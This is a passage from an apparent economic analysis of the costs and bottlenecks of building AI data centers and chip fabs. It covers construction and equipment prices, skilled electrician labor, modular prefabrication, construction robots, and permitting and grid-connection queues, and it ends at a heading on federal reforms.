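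These shares are smaller when the developer counts costs by the year, because buildings outlast chips. Epoch AI's yearly model spreads each purchase over its useful life and adds the cost of capital. The yearly cost is about 24 percent of the purchase price for servers, but only 13 percent for the building. With the figures above, servers and networking cost $6.2 billion a year, construction $1.6 billion and electricity roughly $0.6 billion. Labor, land and permits are about 6 percent of the yearly total of $8.5 billion. Epoch AI calculates that the total would be $13 billion if the chips lasted three years, which would make the share 4 percent, and $7 billion if they lasted seven, which would make it 8 percent.

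Epoch AI also finds that the price of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the slow inputs needed per calculation can keep falling even if each gigawatt needs as many as before.

### Rising construction costs

Cushman & Wakefield's range for the United States and Canada is $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt without chips, as CRE Daily reports. Epoch AI's $12 billion per gigawatt is the same as $12 million per megawatt, which is in the lower part of that range. At the top of the range, construction would cost $23.3 billion per gigawatt, and labor, land and permits would take about 16 percent of the whole budget instead of 11. (This assumes that the guide counts megawatts of IT power. If it counts power for the whole facility, its figures per IT megawatt would be 20 to 40 percent higher.)

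Epoch AI took its building costs from an index by the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend, so that index can't provide a second check on them. It does allow comparisons between places. Turner & Townsend's *Data centre cost trends* lists Tokyo, Singapore and Zurich as the most expensive markets, at $15.2, $14.5 and $14.2 per watt, or about $14 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt.

Data center construction costs per megawatt have risen by an average of 21 percent since the fourth quarter of 2024, or more than 10 percent a year, according to Cushman & Wakefield figures reported in IREI's *Data center construction costs rise 21% per-MW* (2026). General inflation over the same period was about 5 percent. Turner & Townsend found a slower rise worldwide, with costs up 5.5 percent in 2025 after 9.0 percent in the previous year's report, according to IREI's *Turner & Townsend releases data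 center construction cost index* (2025).

The two firms measure different things. Turner & Townsend's *AI data center rush raises alarm over construction supply chain* gives 5.5 percent as an average across 52 markets for traditional, air-cooled data centers. AI data centers need liquid cooling and cost 7 to 10 percent more to build, according to Building's *Power availability cited as major barrier in survey of data centre sector*. A shift toward liquid cooling could therefore account for some of the faster rise in North America. Some increases were also far above the average. In Turner & Townsend's survey, 21 percent of respondents said that construction bids had risen by more than 15 percent in a year.

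Labor and land explain only part of the rise in costs, because equipment and materials, most of them factory products, have also become more expensive. CRE Daily reports that between December 2021 and early 2026, prices rose 60 percent for switchgear, 46 percent for copper, 33 percent for generators and motors, 32 percent for cooling equipment and 29 percent for transformers.

The increase is affordable for the project as a whole. Adding 21 percent to a $12 billion construction bill costs $2.5 billion, less than 7 percent of the price of the data center including its chips. Developers are still planning more projects, and Cushman & Wakefield estimates the pipeline at nearly $2.3 trillion. But only $492 billion of that is under construction, so most of these developers have not yet paid the higher prices.

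### Why published shares differ

Much of the disagreement between published figures comes from whether they include chips. Land accounts for 7 percent of a data center's cost without chips and 2 percent with them. Applying the 7 percent share to a $38 billion project that includes chips would overestimate the cost of land by about $1.8 billion.

Some cost benchmarks leave out much more than chips. The property firm JLL publishes costs for the "shell and core" of an air-cooled data center, which exclude land and computing equipment. KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) covers ordinary cloud data centers and leaves out substations, fiber connections and the fitting-out of server rooms. It also excludes unusual expenses, such as major grid upgrades and exceptional planning obligations. Excluding these makes it easier to compare typical projects, but it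 leaves out some of the costs that come from slow inputs at difficult sites.

Labor costs are hard to find in these budgets because most of them list parts of the building, such as electrical systems, cooling and the shell, and may have no separate line for labor. Cushman & Wakefield's largest item is power infrastructure, at 21 percent of construction costs, which presumably pays for both the switchgear and cables and the electricians who install them.

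The price of land can also include the value of a grid connection. Cushman & Wakefield reports that land values are diverging sharply between sites with power and sites without it. A developer who pays extra for a site with power avoids the years it would take to get a connection elsewhere, but the budget records the extra as a land cost.

Comparing countries is one way around the problem, since equipment costs about the same everywhere. KPMG finds that owner-supplied equipment costs only 8 percent more in the Nordic countries, the highest-cost region in Europe, than in Spain, the lowest. Building work costs $6.7 million per megawatt in Spain and $8.5 million in the United Kingdom, 26 percent more. KPMG attributes the difference to wages, the number of contractors, the complexity of planning and utility connections, among other things. Most of these are slow inputs. For a gigawatt, the difference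 comes to $1.8 billion, about 5 percent of Epoch AI's total.

The gaps in Asia are wider. Cushman & Wakefield's mid-range costs, as reported by TechNode Global, are $6.5 million per megawatt in Taiwan, $10.6 million in South Korea and $16 million in Japan. Building a gigawatt in Japan would cost $9.5 billion more than in Taiwan, equal to a quarter of Epoch AI's total for a complete data center. Local conditions can clearly affect costs, but these figures don't show how much of the difference comes from labor.

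### A leading-edge fab

Machines take up an even larger part of a fab's budget. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, which has helped build close to 300 fabs, told an industry conference that a large new one costs more than $20 billion, Semiconductor Digest reports. The facility itself accounts for $4 billion to $6 billion, and most of the remaining $15 billion or so goes to the tools that make the chips.

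A chip factory can have a cleanroom of 40,000 square meters with 2,000 tools. Builders pour 785,000 cubic yards of concrete and lay 5,600 miles of cable. Each tool needs about 50 connections for power, water, gases and other services, so many of the workers are electricians and pipefitters who install them.

Blaschitz also says this takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. If we assume an hour costs $60 with overtime and benefits, on-site labor costs $1.8 billion to $2.4 billion. That is 9 to 12 percent of the cost of a $20 billion fab and around 40 percent of the cost of the facility. Labor's share of the facility cost is somewhat higher than the third assumed for the data center, perhaps because a fab needs so many connections. Paying workers twice as much would raise the cost of the fab by about a tenth.

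There is no comparable figure for land and approvals at the fab, but if they cost about $1.1 billion, as in the gigawatt data center, they would make up around 5 percent of the fab's cost.

The cost of constructing a fab also depends heavily on where it is built. Blaschitz says that construction costs about twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan and takes about twice as long, while the tools cost about the same. The effect on the total depends on which country the $4 billion to $6 billion for the facility describes. If $5 billion is the American price, the whole fab costs $20 billion in the United States, 14 percent more than the $17.5 billion it would cost in Taiwan. If $5 billion is the Taiwanese price, the American fab costs $25 billion, 25 percent more than the $20 billion it would cost in Taiwan.

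Blaschitz attributes the gap largely to experience. Taiwanese builders have excellent suppliers and build fabs so often that their drawings need only half the detail of Western ones. This suggests that construction isn't inherently slow and expensive. If American contractors built fabs continuously, they might close part of the gap, even without robots.

### Wages hidden in the price of equipment

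The 8 percent for labor in the data center budget covers only the wages of people on the building site. But the companies that make the servers, transformers and chillers also pay wages, and so do their suppliers.

Suppose a company sells a server for $100. It pays $60 for parts and $10 in wages, and the remaining $30 goes to the owners of its factory. The company's own wages are 10 percent of the price. If the makers of the parts and their suppliers pay out half of the $60 in wages, workers receive another $30. Labor's total share is then 40 percent, and capital's is 60 percent.

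Economists call the second figure the network-adjusted capital share. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) defines its version, the network-adjusted private capital share, as the part of a dollar spent on a product that ultimately pays for what capital contributed, all the way down the supply chain. In symbols, the share *n*ⱼ for industry *j* is

*n*ⱼ = *k*ⱼ + Σᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ*n*ᵢ,

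where *k*ⱼ is the part of each dollar of sales that goes to the industry's own capital, and *a*ᵢⱼ is the part that it spends on goods from industry *i*. For the server, this gives 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. Because industries buy from one another, economists have to solve for all the shares at once.

The Stanford lab tracks this number because it should rise toward 100 percent as machines take over production. At 100 percent, no one along the supply chain would earn a wage, and the lab would regard production as a full self-replicating loop. But national accounts generally treat payments to landowners as income from capital, so an industry with a share of 100 percent would no longer need workers but could still depend on land and minerals.

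The electronics industry is far from that point. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, puts the network-adjusted capital share for American computers and electronics at around 50 percent and calls it very stable. The Stanford lab's July 2026 update describes the share for electronics as flat or slightly decreasing. The highest share in any industry is also flat, and lower than it was earlier this century.

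Electronics is one of 12 indicators in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker (originally the Takeoff Tracker). The tracker compares each indicator with simulations in which the indicator stays near its 2010 level. A value higher than in 80 percent of the simulations counts as mild evidence that AI is transforming the economy, and a value higher than in 95 percent counts as strong evidence. The lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) found no evidence in seven indicators as of May, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two. By July, interest rates had moved from no evidence to mild evidence.

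One of the two strong indicators is capital's share of income in the whole economy, which has been rising for decades. The electronics share is a better test of whether the production loop is becoming independent of labor, and so far it shows no sign of that. The test is imperfect because it covers all American electronics, while AI chips are a small and unusual part of the industry and come mostly from Taiwan. Statistics on purchases between industries also take time to compile, so they may not yet show the effects of the latest AI systems.

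The 50 percent figure gives a rough estimate of the labor hidden in the data center's purchases. If half of the $32 billion for servers, other equipment and materials ends up as wages, that adds $16 billion to the $3 billion for site workers, and labor's share of the entire budget rises from 8 percent to half. The 50 percent figure is probably too high for AI servers, because their chips bring in large profits, which count as income from capital. Not all of this labor is a slow input either, since some of the wages go to chip designers and programmers, whose work AI may take over long before it can wire a building.

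The hidden labor can also be a tiny share of a data center's cost and still be essential. Without the construction workers who built the fab, there would be no chips to put in the data center. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, which reports estimates by the investment firm Bernstein, says that the company that manufactures the chips receives about 3 percent of what a data center costs, or $1.1 billion per gigawatt. Construction workers' wages were about a tenth of the fab's cost, so if half of that $1.1 billion goes toward paying off the fab, those wages account for less than $60 million, or about 0.15 percent of the data center's budget.

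### What a late permit costs

Waiting for a permit can cost a developer far more than the permit itself. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, models the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt data center in the United States. Opening a year late reduces that value by $543 million, or about 5.5 percent, and opening three months late reduces it by $178 million. Doubling the price of electricity reduces it by $441 million, losing the usual state tax breaks by $338 million, and moderate tariffs on servers by $172 million.

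If the loss grows in proportion to size, a gigawatt data center that opens a year late loses about $5.4 billion. That is more than the $4.1 billion for labor, land and permits combined, and more than 20 times the assumed cost of permits and legal work. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because much of the data is private, but even a much smaller loss would exceed the cost of the permits.

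The loss could be much larger for a company that uses the computing itself. Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, says in a podcast interview that computing costs AI labs about $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, while Anthropic's revenue has gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. If these are yearly figures, opening a gigawatt data center a year late could hold back up to $50 billion in revenue. The loss would be smaller at most sites, because $50 million is the top of the range and a lab short of computing can serve its best-paying customers first.

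Delays may also explain why developers build in places that aren't cheaper. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, finds that a 100-megawatt data center has about the same total cost in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States. It suggests that American companies may be interested in the Emirates partly as insurance against delays at home.

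How much a delay costs depends on when it happens. Chips are the most expensive part of a data center and usually arrive near the end of construction, so a developer who is still waiting for a permit may not have spent much yet. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that this could change as operators sign longer contracts with fixed delivery dates. The chips would then arrive on schedule and sit in a warehouse until the site had power.

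## Skilled trades and the automation of construction

High wages can quickly draw electricians away from housebuilding, but training new ones takes years. Builders can also build more with the electricians they have by moving part of the work into factories or giving it to machines.

### Who builds a data center

*The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that a 50-megawatt data center building in the United States takes 18 to 24 months to build once the permits are in place. Equipment operators and laborers spend four to six months preparing the ground and foundations. Ironworkers and concrete crews then put up the frame, walls and roof in about three and a half months. Installing power and cooling inside takes another 7 to 11 months, and testing takes at least three more.

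Electricians work 30 to 40 percent of the construction hours. They install switchgear and transformers, run cable trays and conduit, pull cables from the grid connection to the server racks, and then connect, label and test each cable. A rack of AI servers draws 40 to 50 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 in an older data center, according to *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Pipefitters weld and connect the pipes that carry coolant to the racks and heat away from them.

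Commissioning engineers start up and test each piece of equipment by itself, then each system, and finally the whole building while they simulate failures. For example, they cut one of the two power feeds, stop a pump, or restart the site from a complete blackout. They also confirm that every sensor and switch reports correctly to the control system. A large site has hundreds of power distribution units, each with dozens or hundreds of points to check.

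Much of this work is repetitive. An electrician may make the same connection hundreds of times in one hall, and the next hall may have the same layout. But the soil, the route to the substation, the local electrical code and the faults found in testing differ from site to site.

Estimates of the total labor vary widely. *The Real Bottleneck for Data Centers Isn't Power, It's People* (YazdanPanah 2026) assumes 1.1 million hours over 20 months for a 64-megawatt building, or about 17,200 hours per megawatt. Bontigui and colleagues estimate 12,000 hours per megawatt for the power and cooling fit-out alone. CSIS assumes five person-years per megawatt, or roughly 10,000 hours, for the whole job.

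The peak number of workers on site is even less certain. YazdanPanah cites a study's estimate of 0.7 to 2 workers per megawatt, but then uses 750 workers for the 64-megawatt building, which is almost 12 per megawatt. OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene needed more than 9,000 workers at its peak, or more than 7.5 per megawatt, so the study's estimate is probably much too low for AI data centers.

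These hours also suggest that labor costs less than the 8 percent of the budget estimated earlier. A field electrician costs about $63 an hour with overtime and site premiums, according to Bontigui and colleagues. At that rate, 17,200 hours per megawatt cost $1.1 million, about 3 percent of the budget, although contractors also charge for supervision and profit.

### How scarce the workers are

Official data show a tight construction labor market. Unemployment among construction workers was 3.6 percent in October 2026, compared with 4.1 percent across all industries, according to Contractor Magazine's *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October* (2026). But construction employment grew only 1.3 percent in the year to September, while hourly wages rose 4.3 percent, according to the Associated General Contractors' *Contractors Add 11,000 Jobs in September, Construction Unemployment Rate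 Drops to 3.5%* (2026).

Workers are also moving between types of construction. In *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that trade contractors who work on data centers, factories and offices added 80,600 jobs in the year to November, while those who work on houses lost 27,800. In the year to early 2026, pay rose 6.7 percent at nonresidential electrical contractors and 2.6 percent at residential ones. KPMG, which analyzed the federal wage data, found this gap was the widest since at least 2000.

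Wage premiums at individual sites can be much larger. The developer Crusoe raised pay by 30 percent to bring workers to Abilene. One local electrician estimates that data centers there pay at least three times as much as local subcontractors.

Contractors' figures sound more alarming. The trade group Associated Builders and Contractors says the industry needs 349,000 net new workers in 2026. That figure covers all construction, and *高薪抢工，美国数据中心建设告急* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article in 金融时报, points out that most of those workers would replace retirees. In AGC's 2026 survey, 42 percent of firms said that labor shortages had delayed projects, down from 45 percent a year earlier. Among firms trying to hire electricians, 81 percent had difficulty. Yet 37 percent of all firms had cut their staff by at least 5 percent. These figures are useful evidence of hiring trouble, but AGC lobbies for more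 public training money, so it has a reason to emphasize the shortage.

The country as a whole has enough electricians for a large buildout. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 821,000 in 2025. If a megawatt takes 6,000 electrician-hours (35 percent of YazdanPanah's total), building 20 gigawatts a year would occupy about 60,000 electricians, or 7 percent. CSIS assumes only 1,800 electrician-hours per megawatt, which would lower the number to 18,000. But if the build rate doubled three times, the higher figure would rise to 480,000, more than half of the trade.

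Forecasts of labor demand can also be too high if they assume that every project is built at the same time. Dwarkesh scales up an earlier count of 5,000 workers at Abilene to get 417,000 for 100 gigawatts, though he calls the calculation naive. If builders spread the 100 gigawatts evenly over five years and each site took two years, only 40 gigawatts would be under construction at once, and the same method would give about 167,000 workers.

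Shortages appear first in particular places and jobs. IBEW's *The DATA CENTER Surge* describes a Louisiana branch of the electricians' union that has 500 members, nearly all already working, and has to find another 1,000 or 2,000. YazdanPanah finds that a typical Midwestern region could supply most of the trades for an average crew of 300, but would be short of electricians, pipefitters and several others when the crew peaks at 750. *The Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026), from ThinkSet, a consulting firm's magazine, lists site superintendents and commissioning managers among the hardest jobs to fill. Bontigui and colleagues expect a national shortage of electricians to emerge in 2027, most severely in states such as Texas and Ohio, but they assume builders will keep using as much labor per gigawatt as they do now.

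### Training and licensing

Most electricians in the United States learn through an apprenticeship of four or five years, with classes and about 2,000 hours of paid work each year. Most states then require them to pass a test and get a license. Someone who starts in late 2026 will qualify in 2030 or 2031. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 72,700 openings for electricians each year until 2035, but many of these will replace people who leave. It projects that the number of electricians will grow by 75,900 over the decade, less than 1 percent a year.

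CSIS estimates that by 2030 AI will require between 63,000 and 140,000 more skilled workers than the normal growth of the trades would provide. It says the biggest obstacle to training them is perhaps a shortage of instructors. An electrician with data center experience may earn $80,000 to $120,000 a year in the field, while instructors often earn $50,000 to $70,000. The boom in demand for electricians therefore also makes it harder to hire people to train them.

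Some remedies work faster. Apprentices do useful work long before they qualify, and AI could help novices with unfamiliar tasks. States can also recognize one another's licenses, which lets electricians move to where the work is but doesn't increase the national supply. Oxford Economics says that license recognition, apprenticeships and a weak housing market have already brought some relief.

Technology companies have started to pay for training in the skilled trades. Meta plans to spend $115 million in 2026, and Google has committed $50 million, according to 金融时报. These sums are small next to the cost of a single data center, so they are weak evidence of how long the companies expect to need electricians.

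### Moving the work into factories

Builders can avoid some of the shortage by moving the wiring and pipework into factories. The basic unit is a skid, a steel frame on which factory workers mount and connect several pieces of equipment. A skid with walls and a roof is called a module. A power module might contain switchgear, batteries and the equipment that keeps servers running during a power failure, wired together.

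Engineers have to settle the design of the whole electrical system first, because changes are expensive once the factory has started. Workers then assemble the module, run it at full load and fix any defects. Meanwhile, other crews can prepare the ground and put up the building at the site. Trucks then deliver the module, a crane lifts it onto its foundation, and electricians connect it to the grid supply and the servers.

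Bontigui and colleagues estimate that moving the power and cooling work into factories cuts site labor for the fit-out by about 63 percent, from 12,000 to 4,500 hours per megawatt. Hours for licensed electricians fall by about 85 percent. If the shell is also built from factory-made parts, construction takes about 36 percent less time than building everything on site. They calculated these figures for a model building, though they consulted several developers and suppliers. Results from actual projects are harder to compare because companies report different things.

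| Project | Factory-made parts | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Project Houdini | Sections of server hall | Installation takes 2–3 weeks instead of up to 15 |
| Vertiv, Dublin (60 megawatts) | 56 power skids | 75% less labor on site |
| Crusoe, Abilene | About 672 wall panels per building | Each building weathertight in under 8 weeks |
| QTS, Cedar Rapids (420 megawatts) | Steel frame | Building finished in about 11 months |
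| Compass | 70–85% of each building | Frame and roof up in 18–21 days |

The Dublin figure comes from *Hyperscale Cloud Computing Provider Goes Modular for Rapid Deployment of Needed Capacity*, a case study by Vertiv, which sold the equipment. Amazon's system can also save more than 50,000 hours of electricians' time per module, according to Bontigui and colleagues. That is more time than electricians would spend on several megawatts by any of the estimates above, so "module" here probably means a whole server hall rather than a single 45-foot skid.

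Putting up the shell quickly isn't enough to finish a data center quickly. Meta had put up eight fabric-covered halls in Ohio by April 2026, nine months after announcing them, while the first five permanent buildings there had taken two to three years. But the fabric halls don't speed up the work on power, cooling or testing. Finishing a building early also doesn't help if the chips or the electricity arrive later.

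Building modules in factories and trucking them to the site also has limits. Vertiv's modules take more than a year to arrive, and the company favors large orders. A truckload wider than about 16 feet may need a separate engineering review in every state it crosses, each taking one to three weeks. Some operators and contractors also complain of unreliable modules, which a field crew may have to repair. Much of the final testing has to happen on site, because the grid supply, generators and batteries are connected only there.

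### How much labor disappears

Moving 7,500 hours of work per megawatt off the building site reduces total labor by less than that, because factory workers still have to wire the modules. Bontigui and colleagues don't give the number of factory hours, which depends on how productive the factory workers are. If they get as much done per hour as site workers, total labor stays at 12,000 hours per megawatt. If they are 50 percent more productive, the 7,500 hours become 5,000, and the total falls by 21 percent. To halve the total, they would have to be five times as productive.

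The modest cost savings suggest that many of the hours move to the factory. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that a data center, excluding chips, costs $13.5 million per megawatt with modules and $14.6 million without, a saving of about 8 percent. Part of that saving comes from finishing sooner. Schneider Electric, a supplier, finds that a module's hardware costs about 40 percent more than the same hardware bought separately, but the customer pays 13 percent less in total because design and installation cost less.

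Moving the hours to a factory still helps a great deal. A factory can hire people who aren't licensed electricians, train them for a few tasks, and keep them in one place by shipping the modules to the site. Its work is also easier to automate than work on a building site, because the same part arrives in the same position each time. The loop then depends less on a trade that takes five years to learn and more on ordinary manufacturing, which can expand faster.

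### Robots on the building site

Specialized robots can do some of the work that stays on site. The examples here were all on sale or in use by 2024, and each leaves part of the job to people.

Workers traditionally lay out a building by measuring and marking on the floor where every wall and pipe will go. Dusty Robotics, a California company, makes a small wheeled machine that prints these marks from the digital plan. Someone still has to prepare the plan, set up the machine and clear the floor. Hilti, a toolmaker, introduced a robot in 2020 that drills holes in ceilings. An operator drives it into position, it drills every hole within reach, and workers then hang the pipes and cable trays.

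Earthmoving machines need less precision and have more room to work. Built Robotics has fitted excavators with equipment that lets them dig trenches without a driver, and built a machine that drives steel posts into the ground for solar farms. People still plan and supervise the work. In 2024 the power company AES introduced Maximo, a robot that lifts solar panels into place. AES said it could halve installation time and cost, but a company's figure for its own new product is weak evidence of what other builders would save. Electricians still have to connect the panels.

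Cable work is harder to automate. Powered winches already help pull heavy cables, but a worker has to guide the cables around corners, strip the ends and fasten them correctly. Builders can avoid some of this work the way electric car makers do, by using rigid metal conductors, called busways, that arrive in ready-made sections.

The 1/(1 − *x*) cap applies here too. If marking and drilling took 10 percent of an electrician's hours (a made-up figure), automating both would let the same electricians complete at most 11 percent more work.

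A general-purpose robot could in principle do the remaining tasks. By 2025, humanoid robots were doing paid work in factories and warehouses, such as loading metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina and moving boxes. Those jobs are repetitive and take place on flat floors, but an electrician also has to climb ladders, work in cramped spaces, handle parts that weigh up to 50 pounds and notice when something is wrong. The modular sections of a data center would suit such robots better, because the robots could make the same connections in the same places at every site.

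Builders' expectations for 2026 were more modest. In AGC's survey, 51 percent of firms expected AI and robots to benefit construction over the next five years, but they thought AI would help their own firms most with office work, such as estimating costs (67 percent), reviewing documents (66 percent) and scheduling (62 percent). Contractors may be poor judges of how fast robots will improve, but their answers indicate what they are preparing to buy. The large savings that Bontigui and colleagues calculate come from moving work to factories and don't require robots on site.

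### Why data centers might escape construction's poor record

Construction has a poor record of raising productivity. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson calculated in 2023 that the average American construction worker produced about 40 percent less in 2020 than in 1970, after adjusting for inflation. Improvements in building quality are hard to adjust for, but they also found little sign of progress in the number of houses built per worker. Prefabrication is an old idea, so anyone who expects rapid gains from it would need to explain why the industry hasn't made them already.

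One advantage data centers have over most buildings is that the same customer orders similar ones repeatedly. This gives companies a reason to invest in factories for data center parts, whereas a company that builds one hospital every ten years has little reason to invest in a factory for hospital parts. QTS repeats its power system in units of 1.5 megawatts and stores equipment with long delivery times in warehouses before it knows which site will need it. The developer EdgeConneX estimates that a standard design can supply 30 to 60 percent of the drawings needed for a permit before anyone adapts it to a site.

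The other advantage is that owners will pay for speed. Bontigui and colleagues value each month of earlier opening at about $500,000 per megawatt, or $25 million for a 50-megawatt building. The labor to fit out that building's power and cooling costs about $38 million at $63 an hour. Doubling those workers' pay would therefore be worthwhile if it brought the opening forward by just over six weeks. Ken Simonson, AGC's chief economist, likewise told Osmonbekov that labor costs matter little to developers compared with the income from opening sooner.

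Paying for speed doesn't always raise productivity, however. A developer in a hurry may hire extra workers who get in one another's way, or have tired crews work overtime. QTS estimates that pressure on labor has raised construction costs by 20 to 30 percent per megawatt, even though it is one of the companies that repeat their designs most. There is good evidence that data center builders can save site labor, but it is too early to conclude that they have ended half a century of stagnant productivity. That would take repeated savings, and the same work can be moved into a factory only once.

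### If site hours fall by half

The yearly build rate is the number of hours that crews work divided by the hours each megawatt takes. If crews grow by 5 percent a year and hours per megawatt fall from *h*₀ to *h*ₜ after *t* years, the build rate is

1.05^*t* × *h*₀/*h*ₜ

times its starting level. Halving the hours is realistic. Cutting 7,500 hours from YazdanPanah's 17,200 would already save 44 percent, although the two estimates come from different model buildings.

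Suppose builders start at 10 gigawatts a year (an invented figure) and labor is the only limit.

| Site hours per megawatt | Build rate after 5 years | Build rate after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stay the same | 12.8 gigawatts a year | 16.3 gigawatts a year |
| Halve over 5 years, then stay there | 25.5 gigawatts a year | 32.6 gigawatts a year |
| Halve every 5 years | 25.5 gigawatts a year | 65.2 gigawatts a year |

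While the hours of work per megawatt are falling, the build rate grows by about 21 percent a year. Once they stop falling, growth drops back to 5 percent, and the build rate takes 14 years to double again. If the build rate doubled every year, it would reach 320 gigawatts after five years. To sustain that growth, builders would have to cut the hours per megawatt by almost half every year, which would require robots that could do nearly all the work.

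The assumed growth of 5 percent is too high for construction as a whole, where the workforce grew by 1.3 percent in the year to September. But it may be too low for data center crews over the next few years, because they are still a small part of the industry. If they now include 7 percent of electricians, they could grow by 30 percent a year for five years and still include only about a quarter of the trade. Labor would then slow the loop much less than the table suggests, until there were few electricians left to hire away from other builders.

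Building power plants also takes labor, which CSIS assumes to be six person-years per megawatt of new generating capacity, compared with five per megawatt of data center. If every megawatt of data center needs a new megawatt of generation, halving the data center's labor reduces the total from 11 person-years to 8.5. The same workforce could then build 29 percent more, rather than the twice as much it could build if data centers were the only work. Power plants would account for about 70 percent of the remaining labor, so a robot that installs solar panels could save more work than further improvements inside the data center.

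## Permits, grid connections and local consent

A developer with enough electricians and equipment still needs permission to build. Local officials control land use, environmental regulators control pollution, and utilities and grid operators control the power connection. Robots and higher wages do little to speed up their decisions.

### One campus and its approvals

The largest projects cover whole farms. Ballotpedia News describes a campus the developer Vantage plans for OpenAI and Oracle, with four buildings on 670 acres and an estimated demand of 3.5 gigawatts. The approvals are easier to explain with a smaller, hypothetical campus that needs 1 gigawatt. Its developer has found private farmland and plans to run gas turbines there until the grid connection is ready.

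A developer who wants to build a data center on land zoned for farming asks the county to rezone it. County planners study traffic, noise and water use, a planning commission holds a public hearing, and the elected board votes. Opponents can then sue. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for the Prince William Digital Gateway, a huge planned complex of data centers, because the county had not notified the public properly. The county board had approved the rezoning 20 months earlier.

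A project needs a federal environmental review only if a federal agency has to make a decision about it, such as whether it may fill in wetlands. A 2023 law gives agencies one year for a short assessment and two for a full impact statement, though they can extend both deadlines. Some states, including New York and California, have their own reviews.

The turbines need an air permit. The developer has to model how their exhaust will spread and show that the air nearby will still meet federal limits. For a large new source of pollution, the Clean Air Act gives the regulator a year to decide after receiving a complete application.

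Meanwhile, the utility studies the grid connection. Its engineers simulate the local grid at its busiest, find the lines and transformers that the campus would overload, and work out what to add and who should pay. Dominion, the main utility in northern Virginia, warned in 2024 that its largest new customers could wait up to seven years for a connection. If the campus needs a new transmission line, the utility also has to find a route, get the state's approval and buy the right to cross each owner's land. The developers of SunZia, a line from New Mexico to Arizona, proposed it in 2006 and started building in 2023.

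The times below are rough, and projects vary a great deal.

| Approval | Typical time | When it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning | 6–18 months | Once the developer has an option on the land |
| Federal environmental review, if necessary | 1–2 years or more | Alongside the rezoning |
| Air permit for turbines | 6–18 months | Alongside the rezoning |
| Grid study and connection | 2–5 years, sometimes 7 | Alongside the rezoning |
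| New transmission line, if necessary | 3–10 years or more | After the grid study |

Suppose the rezoning takes 12 months, the air permit 18, the grid study 18, and a new line another 36. Only the line has to wait for another step, the grid study, so the campus can have grid power in four and a half years, rather than the seven it would take to do the steps one after another. Halving the time for rezoning wouldn't bring that date any closer. The turbines help much more, because with them the developer has every permission it needs to start up after 18 months.

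### Delay, refusal and a yearly cap

Approvals can delay projects, stop some altogether, and limit how many go ahead each year. These effects have very different consequences for growth.

Take delay first. Suppose the capacity that opens each year grows at a rate of 0.6, about the rate that Binder calculates for a fully automated economy with construction lags, and that every approval takes two years. Developers must then apply now for what they will open in two years, which is

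e^(0.6 × 2) ≈ 3.3

times the capacity they are opening now. If they do, the loop grows as fast as it would with instant permits. Unlike a half-built factory, an application ties up only fees, studies and an option on some land.

Longer waits make this strategy riskier. With a five-year wait, developers would have to apply for 20 times the capacity now opening. If the growth rate turned out to be 0.4 per year instead of 0.6, they would need only 7.4 times as much, and more than 60 percent of their applications would have been unnecessary. With a two-year wait, about a third would have been unnecessary.

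If officials refuse a share *p* of projects, developers also have to file 1/(1 − *p*) times as many applications. When half are refused, developers have to apply for 6.6 times the capacity now opening instead of 3.3 times. This is expensive, but growth can continue as long as the refused share stays the same and the refusals affect different projects at different times. A statewide ban stops every project in the state at once, and developers who start again elsewhere lose another two years.

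Of these effects, only a yearly cap must eventually slow growth. Suppose an office can decide 100 cases a year, and applications have just reached that number and keep growing at 0.6 a year. After two years the backlog is 187 cases, which adds 1.9 years to the wait. After three years it is 542 cases, which adds 5.4 years. Applying earlier doesn't help, because it makes the queue longer.

Developers can get more capacity from each approval by building larger campuses. If the average site grew tenfold, the same number of approvals would allow ten times as much capacity. But many restrictions apply only to large sites. For example, Governor Kathy Hochul's order of July 14, 2026 paused environmental permits in New York for projects of 50 megawatts and above, according to Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*.

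### Queues for the grid

Texas has the clearest example of a cap. Its grid operator, ERCOT, used to study each large new customer individually. Cobler (2026) reports in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* that more than 1,800 projects then joined the queue, about 90 percent of them data centers. ERCOT couldn't keep up, so in 2026 it began to study projects in batches. The 250 to 300 projects eligible for the first batch would need 200 gigawatts, more than twice the Texas grid's record demand.

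Developers won't build every project they apply to connect. Some apply at several sites and keep the one that gets power first, which is a sensible response to delay and refusal. But each application takes up engineers' time, so applying at several sites can help one developer connect sooner while slowing the whole queue.

Power plants wait in separate queues. Connecting one took an average of 33 months in 2010 and 56 months in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures in PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues*. In 2026, Interconnection.fyi counted 9,018 waiting projects with a combined capacity of 1.98 terawatts. If 80% of that capacity also withdrew, about 400 gigawatts would remain, several times what Epoch AI expects AI in the United States to need by 2030.

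These queues have recently become shorter, as developers withdrew more than 750 gigawatts of requests in 2025. According to the American Public Power Association, Berkeley Lab thinks reforms and market conditions may have contributed. Fewer speculative projects should make the remaining studies faster. But a shorter queue can also mean that developers have given up on plants the grid will need, so its length is a poor measure of how well the process works.

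### Federal reforms

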